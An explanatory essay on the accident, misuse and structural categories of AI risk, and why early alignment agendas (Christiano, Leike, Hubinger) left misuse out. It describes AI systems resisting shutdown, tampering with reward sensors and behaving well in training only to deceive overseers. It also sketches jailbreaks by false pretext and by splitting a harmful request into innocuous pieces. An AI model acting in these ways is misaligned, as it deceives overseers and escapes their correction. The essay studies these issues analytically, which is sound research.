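# Accident, misuse and structural risk from AI, and why alignment research left misuse out

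## The three categories of AI risk and the meaning of alignment

Researchers and policymakers commonly sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into accidents, misuse and structural risks. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. Misuse is harm from people who use an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. A structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes people's incentives and surroundings, or because existing incentives shape how people build and use AI. Alignment research, the technical field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want, developed mostly to address accidents. In 2019 and 2020, most of the field left misuse to policy staff and security researchers.

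The three-part scheme goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published on 11 February that year on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote for the people behind national AI plans, of which there were nearly 20 by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, still divides the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

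### A third kind of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that splitting AI risk into misuse and accidents was already "a prevailing approach in the field", citing introductory texts and comments by scholars and journalists. Their examples of misuse were realistic fake video and audio for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones that find and bomb a target on their own. Their standard example of an accident was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. They expected such failures to do more harm as companies put learning systems, whose faults are hard to foresee, into vehicles and energy grids.

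They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They contrasted this with the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways helped to start and widen the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. If so, the railways contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and they worked as intended.

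Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced such structural effects in two directions. One is that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missile launchers, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI. They left open how plausible this is. They saw the same pattern in less dramatic cases, such as markets that move towards monopoly because AI gives large companies an advantage.

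Existing pressures also shape the AI that people build. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. A planner in that position may buy the weapons even knowing that they are prone to accidents.

### Whose behaviour would have prevented the harm

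The three categories differ in whose behaviour would have had to change to prevent the harm. In a case of misuse, that person is a malicious user, whose motives, incentives or access somebody could have changed. In an accident, it is an engineer, who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. A structural risk has no such person, because the danger would stay about the same if any one of the people involved acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

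Misuse and accidents call for different remedies. Governments and laboratories can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous technology, reviewing research before publication and punishing offenders. People who worry about misuse have therefore looked for lessons in biotechnology, another field where the same knowledge can be used to help or harm. Machine-learning scientists and engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems robust, so that errors or new conditions do not cause a catastrophe, and interpretable, so that people can partly see how a system reaches its outputs.

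Structural risks call for regulation, legal liability and agreements between states, since a company or country that holds back alone may only lose ground. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted help with these risks from social scientists and historians, who are used to studying how segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. They conceded that structural risks are hardest to address between states, which have no common authority, but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

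Dividing AI risks into these categories also divides the experts who work on them. A machine-learning researcher who accepts the scheme has a reason to see misuse as a job for someone with a background in security or biology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead asked for more kinds of expert and close collaboration between them.

The categories can also overlap. In the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author treated structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and warned against reading it as a fixed list of separate dangers. One of them later simplified the whole scheme in a comment, writing that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

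### A fatal crash in Tempe

The 2019 article's main example was a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle, a modified self-driving Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the brittle vision software of self-driving cars, which would make the death simply an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

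Much of this matches what Business Insider reported in 2018 after speaking to seven current and former employees. Managers were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive, a product document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration, and some staff stood to earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. But the same reporters found that two days after that document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's hard braking and swerving, citing safety. They argued that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and that the human in the driver's seat would deal with real emergencies.

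The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings nine months after the article. The findings make accident a substantial part of the explanation again. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

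The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then suppress braking for one second, to guard against false alarms. After that second, the car could not avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The car also had Volvo's own braking system, which Uber's setup deactivated whenever the car drove itself. The companies explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake unit had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's walk with its braking system active and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

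The vision software did fail, and the engineers had reasons besides vanity for disabling the brakes. Whether the crash still illustrates a structural risk depends on how one applies the test. The NTSB named the car's human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If one applies the test strictly, that finding makes one person's behaviour decisive.

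However, investigators also described her distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that mostly works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked on the one who remained. Arizona's oversight was insufficient, and there were no federal safety standards for such vehicles. The NTSB's chairman, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". A different operator might have saved Herzberg, but if many operators worked the same shifts, alone and unwatched, another would eventually look away. The structural reading is therefore a weak explanation of this one death but a much stronger explanation of why such deaths were likely.

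### A program that writes cover letters

A single text generator can cause all three kinds of harm. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, gave some of its members a tool that turns a job advertisement and a worker's details into a tailored cover letter with one click.

Suppose that the tool invents a qualification for the worker, and a client hires the worker because of it. Nobody intended this, and the engineers who train and test the tool have to fix it. Now suppose that the tool works flawlessly, and a swindler uses it to send hundreds of persuasive applications, collects advance payments and disappears. Engineering the tool to write better letters would only help the swindler, so the remedy has to be access checks, monitoring or policing. Both cases are hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and misleading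 advice among the malfunctions of current systems, and scams and fraud among their malicious uses.

The structural case actually happened. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied about 5 million cover letters from the months before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, clients could learn something about a worker from a letter that engaged closely with the advertisement, partly because it took effort to write. Afterwards, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the client got in touch fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since clients could not tell which were which. Clients relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

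No one needs to have cheated for this to happen, and the software worked as its makers intended. The effect is structural because a worker who refuses to use the tool does not make letters informative again. How much harm it did is less clear. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, a result they regard as preliminary. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to model a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In their simulation, clients hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Those figures assume the signal breaks down completely, while the measured change was only partial.

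### Alignment, agendas and scope

One introductory talk, *How could AI governance go wrong?*, illustrated accidents with paper clips, misuse with "some very bad men" and structural risk with nuclear war. The paper clips come from a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable AI to make paper clips and it turns everything within reach into them. This differs from the accident in Tempe, where Uber's software could not identify what was in front of it, because the paper-clip AI perceives its surroundings accurately but pursues the wrong goal.

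Alignment research is technical work on how to build an AI system that pursues what its operator wants. The operator is the person or organization whose wishes the system is supposed to follow, such as the user or the developer. Under an influential definition from Paul Christiano, a leading researcher in the field, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. An AI that pursues something else is misaligned.

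The 2019 accident category covered both incompetent systems and misaligned ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan that Dafoe co-wrote, separated the two. Under its division, a system that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be false is misaligned, while one that jokes about death because nobody told it that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

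That plan is also an example of an agenda, a stated programme of technical research. An agenda's scope is the set of problems it takes on. Shah and colleagues took on misuse and misalignment, and explained why they left out mistakes and structural risks. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. They thought structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply.

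Most alignment agendas of 2019 and 2020, however, left misuse out. The danger was already known. In the same month as the Lawfare article, the AI company OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Did the habit of sorting risks into accidents and misuse lead alignment researchers to leave misuse to others, and were they justified in doing so? These are separate questions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the split already in place, so the categories may only have named a division of labour that existed for other reasons. And even if nobody argued for that division at the time, there could still be good arguments for it.

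## How definitions of alignment left misuse out

At least one funder of AI safety research was sorting the risks into accidents and misuse by 2015, four years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category. Open Philanthropy, which later became one of the field's largest funders, warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). For example, it suggested that somebody might turn AI into a weapon or a tool of social control, or might create an extremely powerful agent whose values conflicted with humanity's interests.

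The following May, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained why the organization would make AI a major priority, in an essay also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He counted both misuse and accidents among the risks with the highest stakes. He thought that if AI sped up the invention of some very powerful technology, authoritarians or terrorists could do nearly limitless damage with it. He put job losses from automation in a third group of "other risks", which he expected to be more gradual and less extreme.

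Karnofsky then assigned the two main dangers to different kinds of expert. Accidents raised technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might one day tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and resist being shut down for as long as it could. For misuse, he wanted institutions with policy expertise to work through scenarios and ask how governments, companies and researchers should react. He suggested starting with surveillance and drones. He did not name any technical problem whose solution would directly hinder a malicious user.

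He had reasons for caution about misuse. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably do no good, and he worried that people paid to talk about misuse would seek as much attention as possible and so bring on regulation early. That is a reason not to fund publicity, but it hardly applies to an engineer trying to make a system harder to abuse. He also expected work on accidents to help with misuse indirectly. Researchers disagreed about how serious accident risks were, and if those risks proved manageable, people could turn to misuse. This second argument is for working on accidents first, and it assumes that misuse can wait.

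### Five accidents and a list of neighbouring problems

On 24 June Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for readers who wanted more technical detail. Its six authors, including Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set out five research problems that they considered ready for experiments. Although its title refers to AI safety, the paper deals only with accidents. It notes that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk.

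They illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- It throws away a stray phone because its designers cannot check every decision about what counts as rubbish.
- It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- It takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

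The people in these examples only want a clean office. If a burglar used the robot to find the safe, the result would be harmful but not an accident.

Amodei and colleagues knew about misuse, which they called abuse. Near the end of the paper, they listed it among six related problems that others were working on, along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy. They asked how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. A footnote defined security problems as attacks on someone else's legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition, and abuse as attacks by a system the adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website.

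The paper names misuse and openly leaves it to others. Amodei and colleagues wrote that research on all six topics, including abuse, had "both urgency and great promise". They did not argue that abuse mattered less or that engineers could do little about it. They may have left it out because there was little technical research on it to build on. They cited six works each for fairness and security but only one for abuse, which they had already cited in their introduction for the military implications of AI. However, a short list of citations in a paper about something else is weak evidence for this explanation.

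Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, divided the field into misalignment risks and strategic risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Misalignment risks concerned whether AI systems would reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concerned how influential actors would react to advanced AI. Misuse no longer had its own category. It would presumably fall under strategic risks, with everything else that governments and companies might do.

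### Christiano's operator

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) proposed that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples because they think H likes them is still aligned, even if H prefers oranges. The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability.

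This definition is narrower than the 2016 accident category. If the robot with the wet mop is trying to do what its owner wants but does not know about electricity, Christiano would call it aligned but mistaken. He also excluded the question of which goals are right, as well as methods such as locking an AI in a secure box, which manage an AI whose wishes differ from its operator's rather than prevent the difference. He stated these exclusions openly and said that a broader definition would also be defensible. The post never mentions misuse, even as an exclusion.

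Whether the definition leaves misuse out depends on who H is. Alignment in this sense is a relation between an AI and somebody, so the same system can be aligned with one person and misaligned with another. The earlier case of the swindler who uses the marketplace's cover-letter tool is an example.

If H is the user, the tool is aligned when it writes the swindler's letters as persuasively as it can. It should warn him about consequences he has overlooked and would dislike, because he would want to know about them. But he intends the clients' losses, and a tool that refused to help would fail to do what he wants. This reading does restrain the developer, because a tool that secretly reported on its users to the company would be misaligned with those users.

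If H is the developer, and the company that owns the marketplace does not want its clients robbed, refusing the swindler is aligned behaviour. But if the owner told the tool to invent qualifications to earn more commission, a tool that obeyed and deceived clients would also be aligned.

If H is humanity, misuse by users or developers becomes an alignment problem. But researchers then have to say what humanity wants, and people disagree about, for example, which weapons a state may build. Researchers would therefore have to decide which goals are right, a question Christiano had set aside.

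| Who H is | Is helping the swindler aligned? | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Deliberate misuse by the user |
| The developer | No, if the developer objects to fraud | Misuse that the developer commits or tolerates |
| Humanity | No, if people in general object to fraud | No form of misuse, but someone must decide what humanity wants |

Even if alignment means trying to do what the developer wants, the definition leaves out some misuse. Suppose the swindler tells the tool that his letters are teaching material for a course on spotting fraud, and the tool accepts this. Researchers call an input like this a jailbreak, because it gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Christiano's definition covers a system's willingness to refuse a swindler, but treats the ability to recognise one as competence. The tool is still trying to do what the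 developer wants, so by this standard it has made a mistake but is still aligned.

The word "operator" and the comparison with an assistant suggest somebody who gives the AI its tasks, which could mean the user or the developer. Christiano did not always describe alignment in terms of such a person. In a December 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, he first described alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, then what "we" want, and his example of a typical failure was a system that works at cross purposes to humanity.

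This looseness did little to weaken his argument. If an AI turns the world into paper clips, its user, its developer and everyone else will object, so it makes no difference which of them is H. The choice of H matters when one party wants something the others would reject, and misuse is the most obvious example. A researcher who worried only about misaligned AI therefore had little reason to say who the operator was.

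A later forum post, *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, gave the name "aimability" to getting an AI to do what its "creator/developer/owner/user" intends, whether good or bad. It argued that almost all technical work on alignment was in practice work on aimability. The creator, developer, owner and user can be different parties with conflicting wishes.

### A single user, and a map of the field

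Seven months after Christiano's post, a group mostly at DeepMind explicitly chose one of these readings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defined the problem as creating agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". Under its proposal, the user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a second system, the reward model, learns from it to predict what the user will approve of. The agent then trains on rewards from the reward model. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge, such as writing a novel, agents that the user has already trained on simpler tasks help with the judging.

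In this setup, the agent's goals come from whoever supplies the feedback. Leike and colleagues said their method was agnostic about the user's preferences and about the ethical and legal framework, as long as there was enough feedback. If the swindler supplied the feedback, the method would produce an agent that pursues his goals.

Leike and colleagues put three questions outside their paper's scope "despite their obvious importance": whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh the preferences of different users against each other, and when an agent should disobey. Most of the misuse problem falls under the first and third. Declining a harmful request means disobeying a user, so the agenda set aside the question of when a model should refuse to help with fraud, for example. Leike and colleagues did not say whether such refusals were less urgent or technically different. They wanted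 a technical treatment of the simplest case, one agent and one user, and did not claim to solve every safety problem.

The paper considers malicious people only as outside attackers. Leike and colleagues discussed inputs crafted by an adversary to confuse an agent, and suggested giving the user a separate channel for instructions that would be harder to fake. These are security problems in the terms of the 2016 footnote. The cooking robot in their example might use a poisonous ingredient by mistake, but they did not discuss a user who wants the robot to poison someone.

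The restriction comes from the paper more than from the method. A company could hire people to give the feedback and instruct them to reward refusals, and the reward model would learn the company's preferences by the same procedure and with the same mathematics. In effect, the company would be "the user", and the person typing requests would be part of the agent's surroundings.

By October 2019, Christiano was presenting intent alignment as one part of a larger task. His talk *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) divided "making AI go well" into three parts: making AI aligned, making it competent, and coping with its impacts. He highlighted the areas where he spent most of his time and wrote that he often wished people were clearer about such distinctions. Misuse falls under coping with impacts, separate from the technical work on alignment, though this placement does not imply that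 it is unimportant.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan that addressed misuse, summarised the map in a comment. He agreed that the main technical problem was to get powerful systems to try to do what people want. He expected that coping with impacts would also need extra work, though it might not be technical. But one of his own examples was partly technical. Under strategy and policy, he noted that concern over publishing GPT-2 had led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when to withhold models. Detecting such text is machine-learning research, so engineers could do technical work against misuse in 2019, even though this map put it under policy.

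### Reasons that were given for something else

Christiano gave two reasons for preferring a narrow definition. A broader one would include subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent", and those subproblems would probably need "totally different techniques". He was discussing whether correcting an aligned AI's mistakes, including moral and psychological ones, should count as part of alignment. Readers could easily take his reasons as grounds for leaving misuse to others, but an AI may make no mistake when someone misuses it. Both reasons might also hold for misuse, but that needs a separate argument, which the post does not contain.

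Christiano came closest to discussing misuse in four other places, and they support different conclusions. *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote, called research on abuse urgent and promising. That is hard to reconcile with applying "much less urgent" to misuse, but the sentence saying so had six co-authors and covered six topics, so it may have been partly a courtesy.

In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for research proposals, Christiano defined alignment broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". That definition covers misuse, since fraud and terrorism do not advance human interests. But he limited the funding to existential risk from "irreversible unintended effects" of AI, and ruled out short-term problems and cases where AI interacts with another technology that poses an existential risk of its own. These limits exclude the use of AI to help make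 a biological weapon, both because the effect is intended and because the danger comes partly from another technology. None of the 20 research directions he listed concerns malicious users.

When Filan asked whether AI posed existential risks besides misalignment, Christiano said there were many. One was that AI could speed up history, so that a nuclear war that might have been centuries away arrives within a few years. He was most scared that AI might change how people work out what they value, and leave them content with a result they would once have rejected. He did not mention terrorists or criminals in that answer.

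In December 2022 he worried that companies would use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" that decline many requests, and that frustrated users would turn against the idea of alignment itself, according to a passage Stephen Casper quoted in a reply. This problem is related to misuse but distinct from it, since a chatbot can refuse to tell rude jokes and still help a hacker. But his worry suggests that he saw training a model to decline requests as an application of alignment methods, separate from the problem he wanted to solve.

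### What the dates rule out

The three-way scheme cannot have led alignment researchers to leave misuse out. *Concrete Problems* appeared more than two and a half years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Christiano's definition ten months before, and the reward-modelling agenda three months before. Of the main texts, only the 2019 map came later, and its boxes do not correspond to accidents, misuse and structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argued for widening the field's attention.

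The older split between accidents and misuse is a more likely reason that alignment research left misuse out than the operator definition of alignment. The split came early enough and was sufficient by itself. Amodei and colleagues didn't use an operator definition, and they excluded abuse by writing only about accidents. Christiano's call for proposals is an even better test, because it defined alignment broadly enough to include misuse but then excluded it with the word "unintended".

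It is harder to show that the split changed what anybody worked on. Karnofsky's technical problems were largely ones that researchers had already taken up, and he pointed to Christiano's blog posts as an example. Researchers may have divided the labour this way simply because some problems were easier to turn into experiments. The texts also came from a small circle of people who knew one another's work well. Christiano helped write *Concrete Problems*, and Leike and colleagues thanked both him and Dario Amodei for comments. The texts are therefore not independent evidence, and the order in which they appeared can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one.

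The split could plausibly have mattered through funding. If a large funder pays for technical research on accidents and for policy research on misuse, a machine-learning researcher who wants to work on misuse has no obvious programme to apply to. This is a guess about incentives, since none of these documents mentions such a researcher.

Christiano's 2018 definition explains two things that the split cannot: why alignment also came to exclude the blunders of well-meaning systems, and why misuse became so hard to see. *Concrete Problems* (2016) told readers that abuse was an urgent problem that somebody else should study. The 2018 definition gave no such reminder to readers who assumed that the operator was the user. When an AI writes the letters a swindler asks for, those readers see an AI doing what its operator wants and find no alignment problem to report.

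Christiano's definition could also be read to include misuse. As it was worded, a laboratory in 2018 could have named itself as the operator and counted training a model to refuse harmful requests as alignment work.

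## What the alignment proposals of 2020 were judged on

By the spring of 2020, alignment researchers had published enough designs for safe advanced AI to compare systematically. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organization in Berkeley, judged each design by the same four criteria. Christiano's definition had only fixed what researchers would call alignment. Criteria also affect which designs look worth developing, and a danger that none of them covers cannot count against any design.

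### Two tests of alignment and two of usefulness

Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards better scores. Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a model pursued whatever earns the best score. The paper-clip AI fails this test because "as many paper clips as possible" was a bad target.

Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the target. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?* (2020), Shah gave the example of a program that learns noughts and crosses and then has to play Connect Four. It might keep looking for three in a row, even though it now needs four to win. Its good results in training did not show which goal it had learned.

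Hubinger worried most about models that hide such a difference. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), he borrowed a colleague's comparison with three people who all live by the Bible. Jesus wants what God wants. Martin Luther studies the Bible to find out what God wants and does it. Blaise Pascal behaves well because he expects a reward in heaven. A model like Pascal behaves well during training to serve some other goal, and may stop once training ends.

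The remaining two criteria concern competitiveness. A design is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger included these criteria because doing nothing is also safe, but it leaves the world just as exposed to the AI other people build.

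He wanted designs that would reduce existential risk overall, and named three ways a system might do so. It could show others how to build AI safely, help with later alignment research, or give its owners a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could challenge them. Such a lead reduces risk only if the owners use their power well, and he did not discuss who they might be.

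### A tree of people answering questions

One of the 11 designs, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, shows how the criteria work. It starts with a person, H, who answers questions with the help of a model, M. Hubinger called this combination Amp(M). Developers train M to imitate Amp(M)'s answers. The improved M then helps H give better answers for M to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

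Suppose someone asks whether a town should build a flood barrier. A human, H, splits this into smaller questions, such as how often the river floods and what a barrier costs, asks a model, M, each one, and combines the answers. After more training, M can answer the whole question alone, and H can use that answer as one step in planning the region's budget.

If this process ran perfectly to its end, M would give exactly the answers that H gives with M's help, so M = Amp(M). Repeatedly replacing the M on the right-hand side with Amp(M), without limit, gives a person who consults people who consult further people, in an enormous tree. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A real model could only approximate HCH, because reaching it would take unlimited data, computing time and model size.

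The oversight consists of inspections. Whenever the developers update the model that H consults, H uses it to inspect the model in training, both by looking inside with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing, and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger said that he worked most on a close variant, which trains the model directly to pass the inspections, and that he was probably most optimistic about it. It is therefore fair to test his criteria on this design.

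For outer alignment, the target is only as good as the people in the tree, which Hubinger thought promising because developers can choose those people and control what they do. Inner alignment depends on catching deception early, because a model that has already become deceptive may learn to hide it. He suggested that overseers could use a simpler check of whether the model chooses its answers by their effects on the world or by how closely they match what the tree would say, since a model that does the latter has no reason to deceive anyone.

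He expected training by imitation of human language to be efficient enough for tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. The design could still prove too expensive if its models are too opaque to pass inspection. Its performance depends on whether people can break every hard problem into easier ones. The system will fail at any problem that needs a flash of insight no tree of people can reproduce.

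### A malicious customer

Now suppose that researchers overcome all these difficulties, and the company that owns the system sells access to it. A customer asks how to poison a city's water supply without getting caught. The system splits up the problem, as it did with the flood barrier, and returns a plan that would work. By Hubinger's criteria it does as well as before:

| Criterion | Assessment when the customer is a poisoner |
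|---|---|
| Outer alignment | The target is still to answer as the people in the tree would, and they are as competent and well-meaning as before |
| Inner alignment | The model pursues that target and has no hidden goal |
| Training competitiveness | Training cost the same, whoever uses the system afterwards |
| Performance competitiveness | A workable plan for a difficult task is evidence of a capable system |

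The first row is the most open to dispute, because Hubinger defined outer alignment by asking whether "we" would like the resulting model, and hardly anyone would like this one. That "we" is as ambiguous as Christiano's H, and could include the city's residents. But in analyzing the tree, Hubinger considered only the people inside it, not whoever asks the question at the top.

Well-meaning people in the tree might also refuse such requests, and a model that imitates their answers would then learn to refuse them too. The design can therefore accommodate refusals. But a refusal earns no credit on training or performance, and might lose some if customers wanted the answer. Refusals would also be easy to evade. Only the person at the top of the tree sees the whole request, so a careful poisoner would split up the problem himself and ask about one harmless-looking part at a time.

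Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, describes a proposal to make the tree safer by giving each person only very small questions, so that no clever argument can lead them astray. This could also make it harder for them to recognize a harmful purpose. Someone who is asked only how a certain chemical behaves in cold water cannot tell what the answer is for.

The inspections could also have served against misuse with little alteration. Overseers are supposed to look for behaviour that is deceptive "or otherwise catastrophic", which would include helping to poison a city. A developer could tell them to test for such help, and in the variant that Hubinger preferred, the model would then learn to avoid giving it. However, he discussed the inspections almost entirely as a way to catch deception.

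Asking about malicious users would also have changed how the 11 designs compare. In microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah, developers train a model to predict data, study its insides to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Developers can train an amplified model to refuse harmful requests, but no training can restrict what people do with knowledge they have already learned from studying a model.

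Another design, STEM AI, would learn only science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would keep it from thinking about people at all, so that it could not easily trick them. Hubinger counted this in the design's favour, and it probably does help against deception. But a model that knows nothing about people cannot tell a vaccine designer from a poisoner, so somebody else would have to screen the requests. That would be a disadvantage if the design were judged on preventing misuse.

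### Two remarks that come close

The word "misuse" does not appear in the overview. Hubinger also did not list misuse among the approaches he was leaving out, which were abandoning current machine learning for a safer kind of AI, gaining a decisive advantage through another technology, and agreeing worldwide not to build advanced AI. He called his four criteria necessary and never claimed they were sufficient. He therefore did not deny that other things matter, but a reader would not learn from the overview that malicious users were one of them.

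He cited GPT-2 once, as a sign that developers can train powerful predictive models competitively. Nine months earlier, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) had described how OpenAI released the same model in stages because of risks that included misuse.

Two passages come close to discussing misuse. In one, Hubinger conceded that people in the tree might "accidentally (or purposefully)" follow a misaligned policy, and referred to an earlier post by Christiano for possible remedies. Following such a policy on purpose does involve ill will, but from someone inside the tree. A customer who abuses a system that works as intended is a different problem, and choosing better people for the tree would solve it only if they recognised what the customer was doing.

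The other passage concerns STEM AI. Hubinger worried that its inventions could create a "vulnerable world", in which advanced AI becomes much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. He took the phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2019 paper discussed, among other things, inventions that would let a few people cause mass destruction. Hubinger's narrower concern was misaligned AI, and he mentioned nanotechnology as a possible source of huge economic benefits.

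The Future of Life Institute interview gives some idea of Hubinger's reasons. The host, Lucas Perry, asked whether social, governance and ethical considerations were part of his picture of alignment. Hubinger replied that many of the philosophical problems were not near the top of his list of dangers, because a tree of trustworthy people could work out what is right. That is a reason not to settle every ethical question before building the system, but it does not address a customer who already knows what he wants and should not get it. Hubinger did not address the social and governance part of the question then, though he later agreed that competitiveness touches on it.

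He also told Perry that he wanted to solve existential risk from advanced AIs "not aligned with humanity". Taken literally, that could include an AI that obeys a poisoner. But he then placed himself in Christiano's camp and explained two kinds of failure: developers training a model for a bad target, as with the paper-clip AI, and models having goals that differ from the target.

### What other surveys left out

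Like Hubinger's overview, Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* does not discuss misuse. Shah selected from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300, on topics from learning human values to theories of rational choice. He said he had barely touched on four areas, including interpretability and adversarial examples, mainly because he had not followed them, but misuse was not one of the four. Even the part on strategy deals mostly with how suddenly AI will advance and how to forecast it.

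Shah's review mentions GPT-2 as one of several language models that are "eerily good at capturing language", and again in the debate about sudden progress. The closest the review comes to misuse is a passing worry that AI might give people technologies they are not ready for. Shah was summarising other people's work, so the omission of misuse is evidence about the literature as well as about him. The evidence is imperfect because he chose what to include and favoured articles with new concepts.

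The pseudonymous reviewer Larks wrote *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* for donors who wanted to compare research organizations. Larks gave each paper a topic label so that readers could search for the subjects that interested them. There were 19 labels, including "Security", "Politics" and "Shortterm", but none for misuse, so a donor who wanted to support work on misuse had no label to search for. Larks called the choice of labels unscientific, and papers on misuse could have gone under several of them, so the missing label is weak evidence that no such papers existed.

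These surveys are also not independent of one another. Hubinger thanked both Christiano and Shah for comments on his overview, and Shah thanked Jan Leike, first author of the reward-modelling agenda, for help with his review. A few people's view of what counted as alignment could have shaped all of them.

### Whether anyone gave a reason

In his talk based on the review, Shah did raise a closely related danger. People are often in conflict, he said, and AI will give them better ways to fight, perhaps until a conflict causes human extinction. He then said he was "not going to focus too much on this". He briefly mentioned two possible responses, which were to have an AI combine everyone's preferences in a way that all sides agree to, and to improve how people reason about philosophy. The rest of the talk was about AI systems that might fail to do what people want.

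Shah's audience could at least tell from this that he had left something out. He gave no argument for leaving it out, though he was short of time and cut other topics too. Amodei and colleagues did something similar in 2016, when they named abuse as an urgent problem before returning to accidents.

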